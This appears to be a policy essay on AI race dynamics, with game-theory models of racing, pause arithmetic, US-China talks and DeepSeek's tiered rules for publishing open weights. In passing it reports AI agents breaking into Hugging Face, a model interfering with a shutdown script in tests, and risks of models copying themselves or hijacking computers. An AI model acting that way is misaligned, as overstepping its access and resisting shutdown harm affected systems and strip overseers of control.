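Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. They let each team draw its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and averaged the risk over all the possible draws. With full enmity and a maximum of 2, their formulas give these risks:

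| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and weak teams seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader will also take risks if it sees a strong rival close behind. But public capabilities don't always make the race more dangerous. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

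*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. If one state is ahead by d after its precautions have slowed it, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With d = 0.4, the leader wins 60% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive, because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

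In this version, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is larger except in such decisive races.

A shorter lag can raise or lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they know how to make it safer. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits unless it catches up, so the risk is lower while the gap stays open. But a very hostile laggard that isn't far behind will gamble on an unsafe version, so the risk falls if it catches up and no longer needs to gamble.

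Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move and an unsafe one. Participants who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those who fell behind still had a reason to make them. Participants were also more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. These two factors mattered more than the size of the risk or a participant's appetite for risk. But an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment doesn't show how people would act if one player's mistake could ruin both.

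The models so far are mostly about how careful the winner will be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is about when two firms will hold back. Each firm chooses how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing chance of disaster. If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race forever. If it is high enough, perpetual racing can't be an equilibrium. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

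Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because that finding comes from a game in which each team chooses its precautions only once. A team in that game can use knowledge of a close rival only to cut its precautions further, while a firm that keeps adjusting its speed can also use it to check that the rival is still holding back.

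### What open weights change

Open weights can narrow the lead, add teams and reveal progress. A team that downloads a strong model can start from it, as Anysphere did when it built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. In the table above, going from two teams to five raises the risk to 60% or more, regardless of what the teams know. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when more developers share a fixed pool of resources, more of that pool goes into speed.

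But a release helps the teams that trail the publisher. Publishing Kimi K3's weights did not in itself bring Moonshot any closer to Anthropic. If the race is between the best American laboratory and the best Chinese one, Chinese releases narrow the gap only indirectly, by letting other Chinese laboratories build on them until one overtakes the publisher. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model, the gap would close at once.

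Open weights also give rivals only limited extra knowledge. Any customer can test a closed model as soon as it goes on sale and learn roughly how good it is. Publishing the weights reveals details of the design, which help followers more than leaders. The capabilities that could upset a rival's plans most are the ones a laboratory hasn't released in any form.

But open weights can also reduce enmity, because losing isn't so bad if everyone will soon be able to run a copy of the winner's model. The risk in the first model is 1 − Δ/e, so openness lowers it only if enmity (e) falls by a larger proportion than the gap (Δ). Suppose openness halves the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.4, the risk drops from 60% to 50%. If enmity falls only to 0.8, the risk rises to 75%.

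Enmity falls only if the losers expect to get a copy of the winning model soon enough to matter. A promise from followers to publish their models doesn't create that expectation, and the leaders keep their best models closed. A government that wanted AI for military advantage would also have little reason to share the winning model.

If free models cut the leading AI companies' profits, they could make a commercial race worse, even though they also make first place less valuable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that earn little from their current technology are more likely to race, presumably because they have less to lose in a disaster.

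The model in *Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out how safe the losing teams' AI is. With open weights, a losing team's model, or someone who downloaded it, can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's effect on safety is larger relative to the winner's, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

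Publishing discoveries can also weaken a leader's bargaining position. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons. If American laboratories published all their discoveries, Washington would have less to offer Beijing in exchange for restraint.

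### Three combinations of belief

How much each side minds losing depends largely on what it thinks the winner will get. The first model gives both teams the same enmity, but the calculation for two teams uses only the follower's enmity, because the leader has to worry about how far the follower would go to overtake it.

If both governments expect AGI soon and think the first to build it will dominate, the model applies in full. Enmity is high, and a lag of a few months leaves the leader little room for precautions. Each government would also have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their best weights. But these beliefs needn't lead to a race if both sides also think that AGI could destroy them, which puts them in the range where Fudenberg and Koh find that perpetual racing is impossible. The most dangerous case would be one where both governments expect AGI to bring dominance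 and neither thinks it could destroy them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed if it doesn't expect AGI soon, even if the United States does. According to the article, China accepts that its models will trail for about ten years while it catches up in chips, and plans to win by putting weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons. The article argues that a government that believed in superintelligence wouldn't be so relaxed about being one or two years behind. If China isn't rushing, the United States has room to be careful. The closest race would then be between American companies, and it would continue even if China disappeared.

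The evidence on Chinese officials fits this second case better than the first, though the evidence on founders such as DeepSeek's Liang doesn't. American policy tends to be based on the first. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks assume that whoever reaches something like AGI wins the competition.

If neither side expects AGI soon, they compete over sales, factories and weapons, as rivals do with other technologies. Neither sacrifices safety to be first to a technology that would decide the contest. Weights spread freely because neither government sees much reason to hold them back, so misuse is a bigger worry than a race. But both sides could be wrong, in which case AGI could arrive before they have any agreement, tests or plan.

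### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Suppose the second case is true but Washington, the leader, thinks it is in the first. The leader has an advantage of 0.2 and the follower doesn't care who wins, so the leader could take every precaution and still win. But because it believes the follower has full enmity, it cuts its safety to 0.2. This raises the risk of disaster from zero to 80%, though the follower has done nothing to cause it.

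Fear of a German atomic bomb similarly helped drive the American programme, even though one of its physicists, Edward Teller, worried for a time that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

A mistaken belief can also be self-fulfilling. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, another sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. A simple game with invented payoffs shows how this could happen in the AI race. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other side.

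| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This side races | 2 | 1 |

Each side does best if both hold back. If a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and p + 1 from racing, so it holds back only if p is above one half. If Washington puts the chance at 40%, it races, even though Beijing would have held back. Beijing sees this and races too, because racing gives it a payoff of 1 and holding back alone gives it 0. Washington then mistakes Beijing's response for proof that China was racing all along.

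Firms that fear a disaster may well have preferences like these. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will stop first.

If racing alone were worth 4 in the table, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do, so reassurance wouldn't help. Someone who thinks AGI would bring lasting dominance at little risk probably sees the game this way. Talks can correct mistakes about what the other side intends, but they can't do much when both sides want to take the prize alone.

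Chip controls show why the dilemma is hard to avoid. An American official may see them as a way to gain time for safety, while a Chinese official sees them as an attempt to keep China weak. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Global Times described the proposal as an effort to restrain China's AI through technological barriers and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark Beijing could cite as evidence that Washington saw a race.

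### When a doubter changes its mind

A Chinese government that doubts AGI today could change its mind quickly. American opinion also changed quickly after DeepSeek released R1. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, according to 80,000 Hours, and people who had thought China was far behind suddenly said it had caught up.

An American model that does years of weapons research in a month could have the same effect in Beijing, as could good evidence that American AI is building its own successors. Chinese officials can also read what American developers write. Amodei's warnings about self-improving AI are meant to slow the race, but they could persuade a sceptic that the prize is real. American spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year might do so too, since a doubter may wonder what the Americans know that would justify it.

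A change in Beijing's beliefs about AGI matters more if China is close behind the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Beijing became convinced about AGI, it could therefore join the capable, hostile laggards that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find most willing to gamble. A country two years behind might have to accept that it had lost, or take longer to become a threat.

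Washington therefore can't base a ten-year policy on Beijing's current doubts about AGI. That doesn't mean it should act as though they were already gone, because doing so is one of the surer ways to end them.

### What a six-month pause would cost

People who oppose slowing down often say that China would use the time to overtake. Suppose the leading laboratories stop improving their models for six months, and the followers are four months behind. If the followers continue at their normal speed, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the leaders start again.

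That assumes the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders. If the followers progress at a fraction r of their normal speed during the pause, the leaders end it 4 − 6r months ahead.

| Followers' speed during the pause | When the leaders start again, they are |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2 months behind |
| Two thirds of normal | Level |
| Half of normal | 1 month ahead |
| A quarter of normal | 2.5 months ahead |

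The leaders keep some of their lead only if the pause slows the followers by more than a third. The pause might slow them that much, because they rely on American models, ideas and chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them.

Those figures suggest that following gains China about seven months, but they don't show how fast a follower would move during a pause. It would probably slow down once it caught up with the American models already on sale, because it could no longer learn from them and would have to make its own discoveries with fewer chips. Catching up would therefore be easier than pulling ahead, but it would still remove the comfortable margin a leader might want.

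Washington has some control over r through its export rules on chips. These rules can slow followers during a pause in a way that closing their American accounts can't, since followers could still train on their own data. The rules would take time to have an effect, though, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working.

The type of slowdown matters as well. ChinaTalk considers two:

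- Laboratories could use less computing power, or less AI in their own research. ChinaTalk thinks this would cost part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing with one or two years. On that scale, a laboratory that gave up half its computing power would lose roughly four to seven months.
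- Laboratories could go on developing new models but wait longer before releasing them. Chinese developers would have nothing new to learn from in the meantime, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow.

Longer waits before release would protect the lead, but they would do little about accidents inside the laboratories, such as the one that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. They would also extend the period in which a rival can't see what a laboratory has. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can't see each other's progress. Outside evaluators could partly fix this by reporting what the laboratories are holding back.

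A pause by the leaders wouldn't slow open models at first. If open developers were four months behind and kept their speed, then four months into the pause anyone could download the equivalent of the leaders' last model. Defenders would get no extra time against abilities that existed when the pause began, but they would gain time against the next set, because nobody would have them yet. If open developers then overtook the leaders, that gain would shrink, and a new ability might appear first in a model that nobody could withdraw.

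### The calls to slow down

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Amodei argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a more capable system could behave. He thought that within six to twelve months powerful misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

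1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check what the company really does.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law would get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

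The first step addresses hidden capabilities. The second addresses the race between American companies, which a deal with Beijing alone wouldn't affect. Amodei also renewed his call for limits on chips and distillation, so that China couldn't overtake while others slowed. In the pause calculation, these limits are meant to reduce r.

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he has since said American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leaders stopped completely for a year, a six-month lead would survive only if the Chinese laboratories slowed to less than half their normal speed, or less than a quarter if the stop lasted two years. Chip controls might achieve that, but Amodei's plan is much safer if China slows down too.

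OpenAI and Anthropic published separate essays on 30 November, not the joint slowdown that some reports date to 1 December. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on more capable ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but they announced no new pause. OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of most of its capable models in September, which it said hurt its competitive position.

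Anthropic's delay covers only part of its work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. If the whole company had stopped for six weeks and its followers had not slowed, a four-month lead would have shrunk to about 2.6 months. In The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. American rivals are therefore the most likely to benefit from the delay.

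Google, for one, doesn't seem to have waited. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is the war of attrition from *Racing to Ruin*, in which the first company to stop is at a disadvantage, while the others can watch and decide later. OpenAI made a similar point when it asked for common standards, so that companies wouldn't lose out by taking longer over testing.

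Amodei wants Congress to pass a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to build the next one. The law would apply equally to American companies but wouldn't bind Chinese ones. If each wait delayed progress by its full length and China never slowed, a lead of six to twelve months would last between two and six generations of models. That is a worst case, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

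Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly to spread good safety practices to other companies, but he argues that competing also pushes them to go faster. In the race models, a strong extra team close to the leader does raise the pressure on everyone, however careful that team is. Whether the better practices make up for this depends on how much rivals actually copy them, which can't be inferred from the models.

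### The US-China talks

Trump and Xi have begun to talk about AI, though not about slowing it. After their September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

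Much about the channel is undecided. According to the technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by VOA, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. One likely reason for a notification is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking an American company's accident for an attack by the American government.

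Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described wider aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both aims could help if a race starts by mistake. Neither side has to slow down to use a better test, and officials who meet regularly may get a more accurate idea of what the other side expects from AI.

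The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Like Xi's speech in July, these statements about human control don't show that either leader expects AGI soon.

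At a summit in Shenzhen on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would start. He had also opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI at the summit, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Guardrails on accidents and weapons might fit both statements, but a limit on the pace of development would not.

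McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a more ambitious proposal in July, asking the American government to prepare for international coordination to pace automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Verification matters most when neither side would stop unless the other did. Beijing might learn through an incident channel that an American agent had broken into a Chinese hospital, but not whether Anthropic had resumed training.

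## Release rules that depend on how far behind a model is

While the two governments were discussing guardrails, DeepSeek set limits on its own releases. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of how it manages "systemic risk", the risk that a highly capable model causes harm on a very large scale. DeepSeek still intends to publish weights, but it will now compare each new model with the strongest ones already available. The closer the model comes to the frontier, the more DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights.

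Earlier in the year DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that even its strongest models would be open. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, an article in the Russian newspaper АиФ, points out that this promise is no longer unconditional, although DeepSeek hasn't said it will close any particular model.

DeepSeek's policy uses relative thresholds, meaning that what the company may publish depends partly on what other developers already offer. An absolute threshold, such as the virology limit that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, depends only on what the model can do.

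### The three tiers

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), evaluators ask in turn, for each risk, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

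The last answer depends on how DeepSeek releases the model. DeepSeek's filters work on its website and API but don't come with downloaded weights. It therefore approves online access and weight downloads separately, and may never release the weights of a model it offers online.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available through an API. The result places the model in one of three tiers.

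| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, test without service filters, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's explicit approval |
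| L3 | Level with the closed frontier or above it | Carry out a red-line analysis, document a safety margin and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis estimates how close the model would come to that level after safeguards. DeepSeek can publish the weights of an L3 model only if it finds a margin between the remaining risk and the red line and records that margin internally. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

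Accounts differ on which models DeepSeek will test without filters. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the test only under L2, but 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that it applies to every model DeepSeek considers publishing. Testing them all makes more sense, because DeepSeek can't tell how dangerous a downloaded copy would be if it tests the model only with its own filters on. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's August model interfered with a shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails as with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

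Testing a model with its filters off measures only the version an ordinary user would download. Someone who wants to misuse the model can also train it further. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to estimate the worst case. A red-line analysis that ignored further training would overstate how far the model is below the red line.

### How the lag becomes a rule

A model that beats every open model but trails the closed ones by four to seven months belongs in L2. It reaches L3 only when the lag in at least one risk area falls to zero. Kimi K3 would have been an L2 model for hacking in July, because it was better than GLM-5.2 at turning known flaws into attacks but well behind the best closed models. If another developer had then published a slightly weaker model, it would have been in L1, even if it beat every open model available a month earlier.

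A model's tier can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek has an L3 model ready and OpenAI releases a much stronger one the next day. DeepSeek's model may drop to L2, where it no longer needs a documented safety margin, even though it is as dangerous as before.

The rule would become stricter for open models if the leading American labs paused. Open models would catch up with the closed frontier and move into L3, so they would need a documented margin just as open developers were about to take the lead.

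### A weak model that is good at hacking

DeepSeek compares models separately in each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a low overall ranking doesn't exempt a model from scrutiny. For example, a model might rank ninth on general tests but have had a lot of training in finding software flaws. The invented scores below measure dangerous ability in each area on a scale of 0 to 100.

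| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 55 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 30 | 45 | 65 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 68 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 48 | 47 | 66 | L2 |

The new model averages 47.5, below the strongest open model's 49.25, so a rule based on the average would let DeepSeek publish it. Under the actual policy, reaching L3 in hacking is enough to keep the weights closed unless DeepSeek can document a safety margin.

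Suppose the red line for hacking is 90 and the model scores 72, which leaves a margin of 18 points. If the evaluators could be wrong by 8 points, and further training by users could add another 6, the margin shrinks to 4. DeepSeek has set no minimum margin, so the committee would have to judge whether 4 points are enough.

DeepSeek could instead offer the model only through its own service, with filters and monitoring. It could also try to remove some of the hacking ability and test the model again. If the new version scored 54, it would be in L1 for hacking, though it might be worse at ordinary programming.

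### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee must approve publishing the weights of any L2 or L3 model. 刘 reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that evaluate models are independent of those that manage releases.

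That separation should help evaluators report unwelcome results, but DeepSeek's own staff still make the final decision, and no outsider has a vote. Some of them work on the products that a release would promote. A rival's launch or an impatient investor could also put the decision-makers under pressure.

Each new model will come with a model card, a public document describing it. According to 程, DeepSeek will use the card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. The card will also include any outside evaluations.

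Even a summary would be more than Chinese developers have usually offered. SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was testing its models for these risks internally, but that Chinese companies didn't announce the details. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, cites a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, had published safety test results.

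Once DeepSeek publishes a model, any outsider with enough computing power can test it against earlier open models and see whether an L1 rating was reasonable, but by then nobody can recall the weights. An L3 safety margin will be harder to check, because DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis and its red lines depend mainly on expert judgement.

Outside evaluation before release would be a better check. DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation from Concordia AI, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. But Concordia published them in late November, when people already had the August model.

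### How small steps add up

If developers may always publish a model close to what is already available, the best open model can become dangerous through a series of small steps. Each developer checks only whether its own release adds much risk, and nobody checks whether the accumulated risk is acceptable.

This can happen when a rule lets developers publish models slightly stronger than the strongest open one. If the rule allowed only weaker models, the strongest open model would never improve. A developer might reasonably ignore small differences because its tests are imprecise, or because a slightly better model adds very little risk.

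Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, and the best open model scores 80. Three firms follow a rule that lets them publish any model scoring at most 5 points above the best open model.

| Release | Score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A publishes a model | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Firm B publishes a model | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| Firm C publishes a model | 95 | 5 | 15 |
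| Firm A publishes again | 100 | 5 | 20 |

After four releases, the best open model has reached the dangerous level, even though every firm has followed the rule and can honestly say its own release made little difference. With a new release every six weeks, this would take less than six months.

Advances in closed models can lead to more capable open ones in the same way. If a rule lets developers publish any model at least 10 points below the closed frontier, they can publish one that scores 80 when the frontier is at 90, and one that scores 100 when the frontier reaches 110. Open models have then become dangerous even though they are no closer to the frontier.

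These rules are flawed because they treat a model's lag as a safety margin. The danger depends on how close an open model is to being able to cause a catastrophe, and its lag behind another model does not measure that. Defences can raise the level of capability needed to cause a catastrophe, but only a separate test can show whether they have done so.

### How much the middle tier stops

Now suppose all three firms adopt DeepSeek's policy, with the red line at 100 and the closed frontier at 110. Each of the four releases beats the best open model, so each is in L2 and requires a red-line analysis. The firms might approve the models that score 85 and 90. For the model that scores 95, they would have to think harder about errors and about what users could add by further training. They should refuse to release the model that scores 100.

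The middle tier uses the comparison to decide when to assess a model's absolute risk, which improves on a purely relative rule. According to 程, DeepSeek also has to record a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. An evaluator with both figures would see that firm A's second release adds only 5 points to the latest model but brings the total increase to 20.

However, the protection is weaker at L2 than at L3. DeepSeek must document a safety margin only at L3, so an L2 committee could approve a model that scores 99 if it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If the closed frontier were at 98, the same model would be in L3 and would need a documented margin. There is some reason to treat the two cases differently, because defenders with access to a much stronger closed model may be able to tolerate a more dangerous open one. But a committee should have to show that defenders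 are using the stronger model.

DeepSeek's policy also can't stop developers that don't follow it. If firm B published a model that scored 100, DeepSeek could then publish one that scored 99 as L1, without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's model might add little to the risk of misuse, but it could add more to the risk of accidents if it were cheaper or more popular than firm B's. The ordinary evaluation might still catch the problem, but DeepSeek would not have to do the red-line analysis, which is designed to find it.

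DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis for an L1 model whenever the strongest open model is near a red line. It could still publish its model if withholding it would achieve nothing, but it would have to admit that a dangerous ability was already available.

Measurement error can also let a developer release a model stronger than any existing open one without a red-line analysis. Suppose a new model is truly 3 points stronger than the best open one, and the comparison has a standard error of 3 points. The new model will appear weaker about 16% of the time and be placed in L1. If the developer tests five similar versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one is placed in L1 rises to about 58%, and the developer can publish that one. To prevent this, evaluators could treat a model as L2 unless it is clearly weaker than the strongest open one.

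Finally, DeepSeek's red lines can change, because it bases them on expert judgement and on what Actualno translates as an emerging international discussion. They should change if hospitals and power companies become better protected. But experts might also get used to more capable models and gradually accept risks they would once have refused. Without the full analysis, outsiders would find it hard to tell why the red lines had changed.

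### An American rule that followed open models

The American government used a relative threshold for closed models in January 2025. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly controlled chip exports, but it also required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model.

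The exemption was sensible because forbidding an American company to send a foreign company a weaker model achieves little if the foreign company can download a stronger one for free. It also made no practical difference at first, because the best-known large open models fell well below the limit. Meta, for example, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

But the exemption would have grown as open models improved. A Chinese developer could in principle have loosened American export controls by publishing a model stronger than some controlled American ones. The rule compared how strong the closed and open models were and did not require the open model to be safe.

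The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with it. The rule's approach would have worked badly alongside a policy that allowed open release based only on how far a model was behind the best closed models. As closed models improved, the policy would have allowed stronger open releases, which would in turn have freed more closed models from control, without anyone having to decide whether the open or closed models were too dangerous to spread.

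### Thresholds that don't depend on rivals

DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed commitments in December 2024 to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what their models could do, and to set up structures for keeping them secure (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). None of these commitments specifies when a company should withhold a model.

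The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closer to doing so. Its first version, from July 2025, proposed red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards and control deployment if its model crossed a yellow line, and suspend deployment or development if it crossed a red line. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework, according to ChinaTechNews. But the framework's lines apply however strong other models are, while DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models at least as strong as the best open one.

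Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking skills. By contrast, the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from building exploits in NIST's tests. Removing an ability can protect people regardless of what rivals publish, but only if users can't easily restore it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets absolute levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" in biology, for example, needs stronger safeguards before release even if a rival already sells a similar model. But the April 2025 version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

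Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, was more relevant to open weights because Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open models. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if Meta could not reduce the risk. If a rival published an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer uniquely enable the attack, so the requirement to stop developing it might no longer apply.

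Developers have an understandable reason to include these comparisons, since a company that keeps a model closed after a rival has published an equally dangerous one loses customers and protects few people from misuse. But absolute limits are most useful before the first such release, when one company's restraint can still keep a dangerous ability from spreading. A developer that wants an exception for later could follow OpenAI's approach and publish both the exception and its evidence that the risk has changed.

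## Government controls on open weights

DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time, and no other developer has to follow it. A government can bind every company on its territory, but neither a government nor a developer can recall published weights. How much a rule can reduce catastrophic risk therefore depends mostly on whether it applies when a developer is buying chips, when the developer is about to publish a model, or after people already have the model.

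### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed controls on exports of advanced AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 23 AI technologies, 6 would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans would cover tools that use AI to write and disguise malicious code, some agents for defence or critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

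The entry that matters most for open weights restricts the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

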